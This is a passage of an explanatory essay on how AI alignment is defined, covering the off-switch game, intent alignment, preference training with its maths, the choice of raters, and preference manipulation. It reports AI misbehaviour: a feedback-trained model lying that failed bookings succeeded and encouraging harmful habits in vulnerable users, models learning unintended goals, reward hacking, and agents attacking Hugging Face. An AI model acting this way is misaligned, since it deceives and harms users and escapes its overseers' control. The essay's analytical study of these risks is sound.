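| Defer | +6 | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deference helps the outsiders a little, because the actions the human stops for her own sake would also have blocked the street. But the total across everyone is still negative, so switching the robot off would be better overall. The robot has made no mistake, since it defers whenever it should and gets the human the best result she could have hoped for.

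A defender of the game can reply that the human's reward function may include concern for others. If she counts each unit of the outsiders' loss as w units of her own, an action that gains her 10 units and loses them 12 is worth 10 − 12w to her, and she will refuse it once w exceeds five-sixths. The reply is fair, since the mathematics does not require her to be selfish. But the outsiders then depend entirely on her goodwill, because the robot gives them no weight beyond what she does.

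### One modelled human and the framing trap

The assistance game includes both a robot and a person within its boundary, so it meets the minimum remedy that Selbst and colleagues propose for the framing trap. Its result also depends on the person's choices. If her choices were modeled as random events in the robot's environment, the robot would have no reason to defer to her.

Whether this boundary is wide enough depends on the claim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to align a system with "the humans in its environment", but they define a game with only one human. They mention a version in which the robot serves a group with competing objectives as an interesting extension, and in the off-switch paper they leave a second human to future work. The boundary is sound for a claim about serving one person. However, they also suggest in the off-switch paper that the two players could, at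 the extreme, stand for the human race and all AI systems. That reading gives humanity a single reward function, which leaves out the conflict between the operator and her neighbours.

The assistance game also greatly simplifies the human. She knows her own reward function, which never changes, and a formula determines how often she errs. In the Wisconsin and Utah trials, real judges responded to the same kind of advice in ways that nobody could have derived from a formula. In terms of the four questions, the game puts the human inside the boundary but holds most of what matters about her fixed.

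*AI Development for the Public Interest*, by Andrus, Dean and colleagues, applies all five traps to AI safety, alongside research on fairness and on autonomous machines that work with people. The authors see AI safety as an attempt to escape the framing trap. Traditional AI research optimises whatever objective the designers specify, whereas safety researchers ask whether that objective matches what people intended. But they think the field remains exposed to the other traps:

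- Formalism: much of the rigorous work assumes perfectly rational agents and starts from their objectives, which carries over old disputes from economics about how people choose and how to combine their preferences.
- Ripple effects: researchers consider them "in a narrowly formal manner". Self-driving cars will change traffic and road design, for instance, and technical work mostly adds these changes to the model without asking whether such cars should dominate transport.

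Their complaint about the assistance game is that it can serve as both mechanism design and an interface between user and robot. Mechanism design means writing rules under which people with different interests still produce a good result, as in an auction. An interface only has to convey what the user wants to the machine. The danger, presumably, is that someone could prove a result about the interface and present it as a result about the rules.

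The authors also recommend checking for the traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is worth designing at all and ending with whether the frame includes everyone relevant. In the street example, designers would then consider leaving the robot off before working on its deference. The authors interpret the field's history rather than survey its papers. In 2021 they described the field's wider social inquiry as limited to threats to humanity's survival, but newer definitions of misalignment cover much more ordinary failures.

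### Trying to do what someone wants

The most widely discussed narrow definition of alignment comes from the researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he wrote that an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

Christiano's definition requires only that an assistant try to do what its operator wants, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes she wants them still counts as aligned. In the assistance game, the same mistake would lower the robot's score, because the score depends on what the human receives. Christiano's definition leaves out the system's competence and people other than the operator, and it takes the operator's wishes as given, whether good or bad.

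Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment in AI comes entirely from what the robot doesn't know about the human, since designers who could write down the correct reward function could simply program it in. Hubinger and colleagues dispute this in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They describe a failure that the assistance game assumes away, in which a model trained on the right objective learns a different goal. They call it *outer* alignment when the training objective matches what the designers intend, and *inner* alignment when the trained model actually pursues that objective. For example, a robot trained to leave mazes in which every exit has a green door may learn to look for green doors. It would get perfect scores throughout training, then walk past the exit in a building where the green door leads to a cupboard. Both definitions take the designers' intentions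 as given.

In a 2018 research agenda on reward modelling, Leike and colleagues took the user's intentions as the target. They proposed training a reward model on the user's feedback, then training an agent to score well on that model. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, quote the agenda's claim that, with enough feedback, the approach works for any ethical paradigm, set of user preferences, or legal and social framework. The method is general because it leaves ethics and law to whoever supplies the feedback, so its success can't show that the feedback was fair to anyone else.

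By 2026, companies and evaluators needed definitions they could apply to events. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, reports that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both class unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it causes harm. METR used the term for the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. By this standard, an agent that does serious damage may not be misaligned if it did exactly what its developer authorised and intended.

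Großmann defends separating harm from misalignment. If any bad result counts as proof of misalignment, people can always decide afterwards that nobody intended it, and "misalignment" becomes an explanation for every failure. Courts avoid this in negligence cases by judging an action on what was knowable at the time. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers eventually did great harm to society, that system would count as misaligned decades later under a test based on consequences, even though it did what its makers wanted and nobody could have foreseen the harm.

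The off-switch example illustrates the same point with numbers. When the human judges correctly nine times in ten, there is a 4 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.1) that she approves an action that leaves her 15 worse off. Someone who saw only the loss might blame the robot, even though it had asked permission and received it. A system can also ignore its operator's wishes and, by luck, do no damage. Harm is a good reason to investigate, but to establish misalignment an investigator needs to know what the target was before the harm occurred.

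### Statements that include more people

All of these definitions require somebody to specify a target, but many researchers don't specify one. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment published from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. 91 per cent did not refer to any specific group whose values a system should follow, and 82 per cent used preferences in place of values.

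The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because pairs of readers agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample also came from papers citing four influential works, most of them about training with human feedback, which probably explains some of the emphasis on preferences. Even so, the figure for groups is high enough to matter even if it is only roughly right. When a paper claims alignment with "human values" without saying which humans, readers cannot see the most important thing it holds fixed.

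One response is to align AI with principles that a fair process has produced, instead of looking for the correct values. Großmann attributes this view to Gabriel and Keeling (2025), who accept that people's values differ. Großmann objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody now has to define a fair process. That is true, but the move may still help, because people who disagree about a tax can often agree on how to vote on it. In the street example, a process that gave the neighbours a say would probably stop the robot, since the operator gains 10 from each action and could not fully compensate them for a loss of 12. Anyone without a say in the process would still be outside the boundary.

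Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, take a different approach and measure disagreement across a whole population of people and AI systems. They ask how likely it is that two members picked at random hold conflicting goals on a given matter, with more weight on goals that matter more to their holders:

misalignment = average over all pairs of c × √(w₁ × w₂)

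Here c is the conflict between the two goals, from 0 to 1, and w₁ and w₂ are how important the matter is to each member of the pair.

One of their case studies involves a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the shop wants to sell its stock, and the recommender maximises the value of the basket at checkout.

Customer and shop: 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32

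Customer and recommender: 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.70

Shop and recommender: 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.25

The average is 0.42. It is 0.09 for groceries, where all three mostly want the same thing, and 0.26 across both areas. The researchers chose the conflicts and weights themselves, so these figures illustrate the method and don't describe any real shop. They still show that we can say whether the recommender is aligned only after specifying with whom and about what.

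The score depends heavily on who is in the population. With every weight set to 1, the operator and her perfectly deferential robot have a misalignment score of 0. Adding one neighbour whose goal conflicts completely with theirs puts two of the three pairs in conflict and raises the score to 0.67. If seven passers-by with no goal in the matter are then added, only two of the 45 pairs conflict and the score drops to 0.04, although the neighbour is no better off. In the researchers' own study of self-driving cars and pedestrians, the score also stayed low for almost any mix of the two, even with their goals in complete conflict, because most of the weights were small.

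Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes a single point in time and ignores power. It counts a customer and a retailer equally, even if one of them controls the software. The measure is more useful for identifying who disagrees with whom than for estimating how much harm a regulator should expect.

The table applies the four questions to these statements.

| Statement | Whose output? | Open to question or change | Held fixed | Left out |
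|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | The robot's actions, combined with the human's | How both players act | The human's reward function and how well she judges | Other people, unless she cares about them |
| Intent alignment | One AI system's behaviour | What the system is trying to do | The operator and her wishes | Whether it succeeds; whether the wishes are good |
| Outer and inner alignment | A trained model's behaviour | The training objective and the goal the model learns | The designers' intentions | Whether those intentions are good for others |
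| Reward modelling | An agent trained on a user's feedback | The reward model and the agent | The user's ethics, and the law | Whether the user speaks for anyone else |
| OpenAI's and METR's 2026 definitions | What an AI system does | Whether it acted as authorised and intended | What the developer authorised and intended | Harm from behaviour that met both tests |
| Fair process | A system that follows agreed principles | The principles | The rules and membership of the process | People with no part in the process |
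| Population measure | The goals of a group of people and AI systems | Who is in the group and what they want | Their goals at one moment | Power, and change over time |

### When everyone's robot is aligned

Suppose two neighbours each own a robot like the one in the street example. Every action that a robot's owner approves gives her a payoff of 10 and the other neighbour a payoff of −12. Each owner can expect to gain 0.6 × 10 = 6 from her own robot and lose 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 from her neighbour's, a net loss of 1.2. Both would be better off if neither had a robot, even though each robot is perfectly aligned with its owner. But neither gains by giving hers up alone, because she would lose the 6 and still suffer the 7.2.

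Großmann argues more generally that alignment does not compose. A group of individually aligned systems may not be aligned, and even an aligned group may produce bad results once it interacts with people and institutions and incentives change, so someone has to check again at every level. Dwork and Ilvento proved a similar result for fairness, showing that fair components can combine into an unfair system.

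Großmann supports the argument with several recent experiments, which are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. De Marzo and colleagues (2026), for example, call an agent aligned when it follows its own default position, and they find that pressure to conform can push a whole population to the opposite one. The experiment shows that agents aligned in isolation may not stay aligned in a group, a useful warning to anyone who tests systems one at a time. It doesn't show aligned agents forming a misaligned group, because agents that give in to the pressure are no longer aligned by the study's definition. Großmann concedes that none of the studies first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

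A single system can also go wrong through its effects on its surroundings. In predictive policing, a model sends more officers to areas with more recorded crime, the officers record more crime there, and the new records lead the model to send still more. Großmann cites Ensign and colleagues (2018), who show that this can run out of control even when the records are accurate wherever police are present. AI systems may also change the values that people later judge them by, which Großmann calls performative target shift. In the assistance game, neither effect can extend to the human's values, because θ never changes.

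*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for systems that match human abilities across most tasks, sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, so that fixing one person's conduct or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Listing structural risks separately doesn't reduce them, but it makes clear that success on the other risks isn't evidence about structural ones.

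"Does not compose" means that aligned systems may combine well but are not guaranteed to. The argument therefore counts against inferring a safe society from aligned models. Großmann finds this inference in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy group, which calls for a halt to AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. This reading is a little uncharitable, because a group can think a solution is necessary before development resumes without thinking it would be enough.

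### How far the comparison with fairness goes

Calling a model intent-aligned avoids the category error that Selbst and colleagues see in calling a tool fair. Fairness involves how one person fares compared with another, so a fairness claim about bail requires at least two defendants and, usually, a court. Intent alignment involves only a system and its operator, so a tester can write down what the operator wants, watch what the system does with it, and reach a verdict without studying society. The verdict may be hard to reach, because intentions are not directly observable and a system might behave well only while somebody is watching.

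The tester still has to say who the operator is. A shop that installs a recommender may want different things from the customer who uses it, so a system that serves the shop can work against the customer. The tester also has to say whether she tested the model alone or with its scaffold.

Defining "good for society" requires a list of the people affected, some way to weigh their gains against their losses, and a date by which to judge the result, so a two-party definition can't work. Even calculating the total of −1.2 in the street example required treating one person's 10 and another's 12 as amounts of the same thing. Großmann cites Eckersley (2018), who used impossibility theorems from voting theory to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. Testing a system alone therefore can't establish that it is aligned with humanity, just as it can't establish that a hiring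 process is fair, because both claims depend on people and institutions outside the system.

This difference is a reason to state the alignment problem narrowly. Christiano doesn't insist on the word "alignment", but he thinks researchers need some term that separates getting a system to try to do what humans want from problems such as understanding what humans want or "solving philosophy". He considers many of these other problems less urgent and expects them to need different techniques. In a talk on the field, he presented alignment as part of the broader project of making AI go well.

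The narrow problem also comes first in practice. Even excellent principles produced by a fair process would be of little use if AI systems did not try to follow them. And some disasters are bad by almost anyone's values. Smart and colleagues quote Burns and colleagues (2023), who assume that researchers can align a very capable model well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" without first settling hard questions about human values. Smart and colleagues disapprove of postponing these questions, because design habits may become fixed before anyone returns to the question of whose values count.

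Responsibility is also disputed. When a robot faithfully carries out a plan that blocks the street, calling the robot misaligned draws attention away from the owner who approved the plan, while a narrow definition of alignment keeps attention on her. Smart and colleagues fear the opposite, that a technical focus on the model helps the companies that build and deploy AI evade accountability. Each concern can be right in different cases. Even if the robot is aligned under the narrow definition, its owner and the firm that sold it to her may still be at fault, and somebody has to examine what they did.

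Buyers may take a claim of alignment to cover more than the evidence supports. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models for access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method produces value-aligned systems, a claim no independent evaluator had checked. Archive users mainly need accurate answers about old documents, and the Parliament can't tell from the term "value-aligned" whether they will get them, or whose values the company had in mind.

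## Training a language model on human preference ratings

When a company calls its language model aligned, it usually means, in part, that people compared the model's answers and training pushed the model towards the ones they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. OpenAI wanted to align the model with the user's intentions, including unstated ones such as getting a truthful answer. Each stage of training had a mathematical objective, but none of the formulas refers to the user's intentions.

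### Predicting the next word

GPT-3 learned by predicting text from the internet one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training minimised this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t in a document, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. If someone types a quiz question into such a model, it may continue with more quiz questions, which is a good prediction of web text because web pages often list them together.

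Ouyang and colleagues call next-token prediction a "misaligned" objective because predicting a web page is different from following instructions helpfully and safely. That judgment relies on a goal outside the formula. Next-token prediction takes the text as given, so a lower loss means better prediction of whatever the text contains, including falsehoods and insults. The objective has no term for alignment, just as the algorithmic frame has no definition of fairness.

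In the next stage, the researchers kept the formula but trained the model to predict good answers that contractors had written to prompts. Questioning the training data and replacing some of it was already a step into the data frame, so the formula alone doesn't show which frame a study uses.

### From comparisons to a reward

The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They relied on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

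P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred, y_l the answer she rejected, and r the score.

In the last stage, the language model itself learned to write answers that score well. Training maximised the average of

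r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, which was trained on the contractors' own answers. On average, the second term lowers the total as the new model drifts away from the starting model, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Without this penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that the reward model scores highly only because its training data contained nothing like them. The final version of InstructGPT also had a third term, which partly restored the original objective by rewarding the model for predicting ordinary web text. This term was added because preference training had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

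The score r, like the parity ratio in a fairness audit, is a formal stand-in for a social goal, which puts preference training in the data frame. The score only approximates that goal. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the contractors who judged the answers were not the users who wrote the prompts, and may have misread what those users wanted.

### What happens to the other 40 per cent

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B to the same prompt, and 60 of them prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model fits this split exactly when the reward gap is

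r_A − r_B = ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the general solution to the training objective. The best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, then

odds of A to B = (0.5/0.5) × e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7

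share of A = 57.7 / 58.7 ≈ 98%

Four in ten raters preferred B, but users now get it about one time in fifty. The table shows the share of A for other rater splits and penalty weights, always starting from 50/50.

| Raters preferring A to B | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90 to 10 | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

The model reproduces the raters' split when β is 1, but when β is 0.1 it favors a narrow majority's answer almost as strongly as if the raters had agreed. Whoever sets β therefore decides how often the model gives the minority's answer, though they may be thinking only about keeping the reward scores reliable.

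Sometimes the minority's answer ought to disappear. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which a model should know about but should not assert in half of its answers. If B, the minority's answer, repeats a misconception, even 2 per cent is too much, but if A and B are two fair summaries of a political dispute, losing B is harder to defend. The comparison data can be identical in both cases. The Bradley-Terry model also cannot distinguish a group in which 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly want B from one in which all 100 are torn and would choose A six times in ten, because it assumes a single underlying score for everyone.

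In the algorithmic frame, the lost 40 per cent does not show up as an error. The reward model predicts the raters' choices as well as any model could, and the language model has reached the best possible value of its objective. The loss even raises the model's score on a common test, in which raters compare one answer from the trained model with one from the starting model, and identical answers count as half a win. The model that gives A 98 per cent of the time wins 55 per cent of these comparisons, while a model that kept the 60/40 split would win 51 per cent.

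A researcher working in the data frame could notice this, because she would compare the model's 98/2 output with the raters' 60/40 split and ask who made up the 40 percent. They might be mostly older people, or mostly from one country.

The sociotechnical frame also includes the people who receive the answers and the company that chose the raters and the penalty. A user who would have preferred B usually sees only A. She has nothing to compare it with, so the company's complaint records may look fine. But she may be able to get B by asking for a different kind of answer, which would take only one extra message. Somebody would have to watch people use the model to find out which of these happens, because it can't be determined from the training data.

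### Other ways to write the objective

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers don't need a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons in one step:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)])

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the older method at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising, and answering single questions, and it is much simpler to run. But in the example above it leads to the same 98 per cent, because it has the same optimum.

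Collecting the comparisons belongs to the data frame, but a study of which optimiser makes better use of them returns to the algorithmic frame, since it takes the labels as given. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice people would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering new judgements. Reuse saves a great deal of money, but it also means that a developer can train a model on the preferences of people she knows nothing about.

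In constitutional training, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares answers against written principles, and its comparisons replace some of the human ratings. The social goal is written down before anyone turns it into numbers, so outsiders can read it and object to it, which they can hardly do with thousands of rankings. Drafting and disputing the principles is work in at least the data frame. Once the developer has settled them, the optimisation proceeds much as before. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers now often generate training data from such documents, but human feedback still plays a central role.

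For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the raters with an automatic checker, such as a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if it passes. The algorithmic frame is sound if the claim is only that the model now passes more of these tests. But this frame takes the tests as given, and code can pass them all and still be unreadable to the colleague who has to maintain it. A researcher who asks whether the tests capture what the user needed is questioning the labels.

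The language model produces the output in every row of the table below, so the table lists the frame instead of the answer to the first of the four questions.

| Objective or study | Frame | Open to question or change | Held fixed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Algorithmic | The model | The text | What any user wants |
| Training on new preference ratings | Data | Also the answers, the ratings and the rating instructions | The formula that turns ratings into a score | What users do with the answers |
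| Comparing optimisers on one preference set | Algorithmic | The training method | The ratings | Who the raters were |
| Constitutional training | Data, while the principles are open to revision | The principles and the comparisons made from them | The model that applies the principles | People with no say in the principles |
| Reward from an automatic checker | Algorithmic, unless someone questions the tests | The model and the training method | The tests | Qualities the tests don't measure |

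### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a screening test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful answers. They were thus selected more for their judgement than to represent users. Over 96 per cent of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim to have aligned the model with "a specific group of people", mainly these contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than with human values in general.

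The researchers checked whether the results depended on which contractors they had used. Other contractors, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the scores carry over to similar contractors, but much weaker evidence about users at large, because the extra contractors came from the same vendors.

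The training contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, which the researchers regarded as high for such a varied task. Much of the remaining disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion. *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that found disagreement in over 30 per cent of the examples in two public preference datasets. The study attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to error, which would mean that raters' opinions differed on more than a fifth of all examples.

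Xu and colleagues object that the major public datasets nevertheless contain one label per comparison, either because only one person rated it or because the developers merged the votes. Merging would make the earlier example worse, because the 60/40 split would become a single win for A, with no record that anybody had preferred B.

When opinion is divided, the choice of raters can matter more than the optimisation. With β at 0.1, a pool of 100 raters that favours A by 55 to 45 produces a model that gives A 88 per cent of the time. Replacing ten of the raters who preferred A with ten who preferred B would reduce that to 12 per cent.

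Xu and colleagues therefore compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. They recommend that developers define the population they want to represent, recruit raters by quota, and weight the ratings afterwards. Suppose the 60 raters who preferred A were all under 40 and the other 40 were older, while the model's users are evenly split between the two age groups. Weighting the groups equally changes the preference split from 60/40 to 50/50, so the reward gap falls to zero and the model keeps giving both answers.

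This correction is possible only if someone recorded who the raters were. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds or training after 2022. Outside researchers can still compare optimisers on public data, but they can't study these models' raters. Some developers publish more. HelpSteer2, a public dataset, was first released with only average scores and later expanded to include each rater's individual scores.

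Representative sampling also isn't obviously the right goal for every question. For medical advice, most people would rather have the judgement of 40 doctors than of 40 typical patients. But a developer who recruits experts can't then claim to have measured what the public prefers.

### What 281 papers align models with

In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed how researchers specify the social goals they train and test for. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, for papers published between 2022 and August 2025. They kept the 1,089 papers that matched at least two keywords, such as "value" or "prefer", then removed groups of papers on unrelated topics, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and identified 497 papers about alignment, of which 281 had a social aspect and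 dealt only with text.

Software grouped the 281 abstracts by their vocabulary into ten clusters, which Dönmez and Falenska combined into seven broad ways of treating alignment.

| Alignment treated as | Papers |
|---|---|
| Combining and optimising preferences | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Safety constraints | 32 |
| Personalisation | 25 |
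| Transfer between languages | 21 |
| Factual reliability and consistency | 17 |

The annotators also labelled the target behaviour in each paper. The most common label was "underspecified" (69 papers), followed by safety (62). Papers often left unclear which behaviour was intended, which values or norms made it desirable, whose judgements counted and how far the results would generalise. Papers on preference optimisation typically used ratings as the standard without explaining what the ratings were based on. Papers on safety often took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether criteria developed for one population suited another.

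The figure of 69 may be too high, since the annotators worked from abstracts and a paper may state its target in the body. The sample also covers only English-language papers in one archive, so other fields may be more careful. But Smart and colleagues also found, in a different sample, that most papers on value alignment never define values.

Dönmez and Falenska use "sociotechnical alignment" to mean the social desirability of what an AI system does, which is broader than the sociotechnical frame. A paper that measures the politeness of a model's answers can count as sociotechnical in their review and still belong to the data frame. Their advice, which fits either usage, is that researchers who have measured only general preferences should say so and avoid the phrase "human values" unless they can justify it.

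### When the system changes the preferences

The description so far assumes that the raters' preferences stay fixed while training brings the model closer to them. If the model can also change those preferences, it has a second way to earn a high score.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this case with a model that resembles the assistance game, except that the AI's actions can change θ, and with it what the person values. In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob starts out hating the idea and values the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values every further one at +100.

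If each exposure counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, the running total is −100 after the first, 0 after the second and +100 after the third, and it keeps rising. Any system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore choose to convert him. By Bob's original preferences, the same three exposures are worth −300. A data-frame study of his ratings would show a difficult start followed by excellent results.

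Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to this pattern. Carroll and colleagues place the usual form of preference training closer to another rule that counts only the person's final judgement, because raters give their verdict after reading the answer. That rule is even more permissive, since a single exposure is enough if the converted Bob approves of it in retrospect, as he does.

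Counting only Bob's initial preferences isn't safe either. If he happened to be a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most careful rule allows an action only if every possible version of Bob would prefer the result to having no AI system, and in this example no action meets that condition.

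They also show that we can't tell from the mathematics which influence is bad. Suppose the AI talks Bob into physiotherapy that he dreads at first and later values. The numbers could be the same, yet most people would want the system to go ahead. To distinguish the two cases, we have to judge how Bob changed his mind and whether he would accept it. The data frame fails here because the ratings don't contain that information, and adding more raters or a better formula would not supply it.

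InstructGPT was less exposed to this problem than a recommender system. Each training episode consisted of one prompt and one answer, so the model could not learn to manipulate anyone over weeks, although an answer could still flatter or mislead the contractor who read it. The risk is greater when developers train on feedback from ordinary users, which they can collect for free.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, simulated users asked for support with harmful habits. Even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded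 encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Extra safety training, or filtering the training data with a second model, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The experiment shows what such training can produce, but not how often such results occur in practice. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and the descriptions of the vulnerable users contained hints that they were gullible.

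Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They were looking for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion or scripting every message in a romance. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

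In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted on the assistant's words or judgement against his own values, often with signs of regret. They were still above average when a user had actually adopted a false belief, presumably because he didn't know it was false.

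These results show that a thumbs-up is a poor guide to whether a conversation was good for the user. They don't show that training makes the problem worse, and another test suggests that it may not. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts and selected the ones that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. Selecting from more answers did not much change the rate of disempowering ones. The reward model neither favored such answers, as users apparently did, nor penalized them much.

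Tailoring a model to each user would give the 40 raters who preferred B the answer they like. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this approach but warns that a system with detailed knowledge of a person could gradually shift her wishes towards whatever is profitable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far, and how quickly, a system may change someone's preferences compared with a baseline. To enforce it, a developer would need to estimate what the person would have wanted otherwise. A simple limit would also restrict the physiotherapy as much as the conspiracy theories.

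### The case for a fixed measure

A fixed set of ratings is still useful. If the raters, their instructions and the prompts all changed between two versions of a model, nobody could tell whether the model had improved or the standard had dropped. By holding them fixed, Ouyang and colleagues showed that people preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. People even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers learned from such results that preference training was worth pursuing, before anyone could agree on whose values a model should have.

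Narrowing a measure can also make it more reliable. Early in the project, contractors had to say whether an answer was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. An insult is harmful in a customer service chat, but may be useful for training a filter that detects insults. The contractors instead recorded what the text contained, such as violent content. Those records can't show whether a model causes harm in the world, but they are reliable enough to compare two models.

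The weakness of a fixed measure appears when developers train against it for a long time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers that isolate a single feature, such as length, and found that reward models and people respond differently to these features. A model trained on such a reward can raise its score by writing longer answers. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which harder optimisation against a reward model at first improved performance on a more trusted measure and then reduced it, though performance would have seemed to improve steadily if judged by the reward alone.

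Developers can guard against this with a second measure that plays no part in training. For example, Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors mark made-up information separately from their preferences. On tasks where answers should have drawn only on the text provided, the contractors found made-up information in 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers and 41 per cent of GPT-3's, so their preferences partly reflected real accuracy. The researchers also ran public tests, and InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two that measure social bias.

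## Alignment benchmarks and simulated workplaces

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers who have trained a model on human preferences usually run it on several benchmarks and publish the scores. A hospital or law firm may take those scores as a sign of how the model will behave there. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) that the scores alone can't support this conclusion.

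They write the behaviour of a product in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model and S is the scaffold, which here includes the user interface. C is the context, meaning the users, their tasks and whoever supervises the work. Suppose two clinics use different products built on the same model. In one, a question about a drug interaction goes straight to the model. In the other, the scaffold makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two products behave differently, but a test of the model alone gives both the same score.

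Alignment here means meeting a user's needs over a whole conversation, such as help with clarifying a vague request or checking an answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence: model-level evidence about training, response-level evidence about answers to fixed prompts, interaction-level evidence from conversations, and deployment-level evidence from a system at work inside an organisation. Most benchmarks supply response-level evidence, but the claims that matter to a clinic are about deployment.

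### What 16 benchmarks measure

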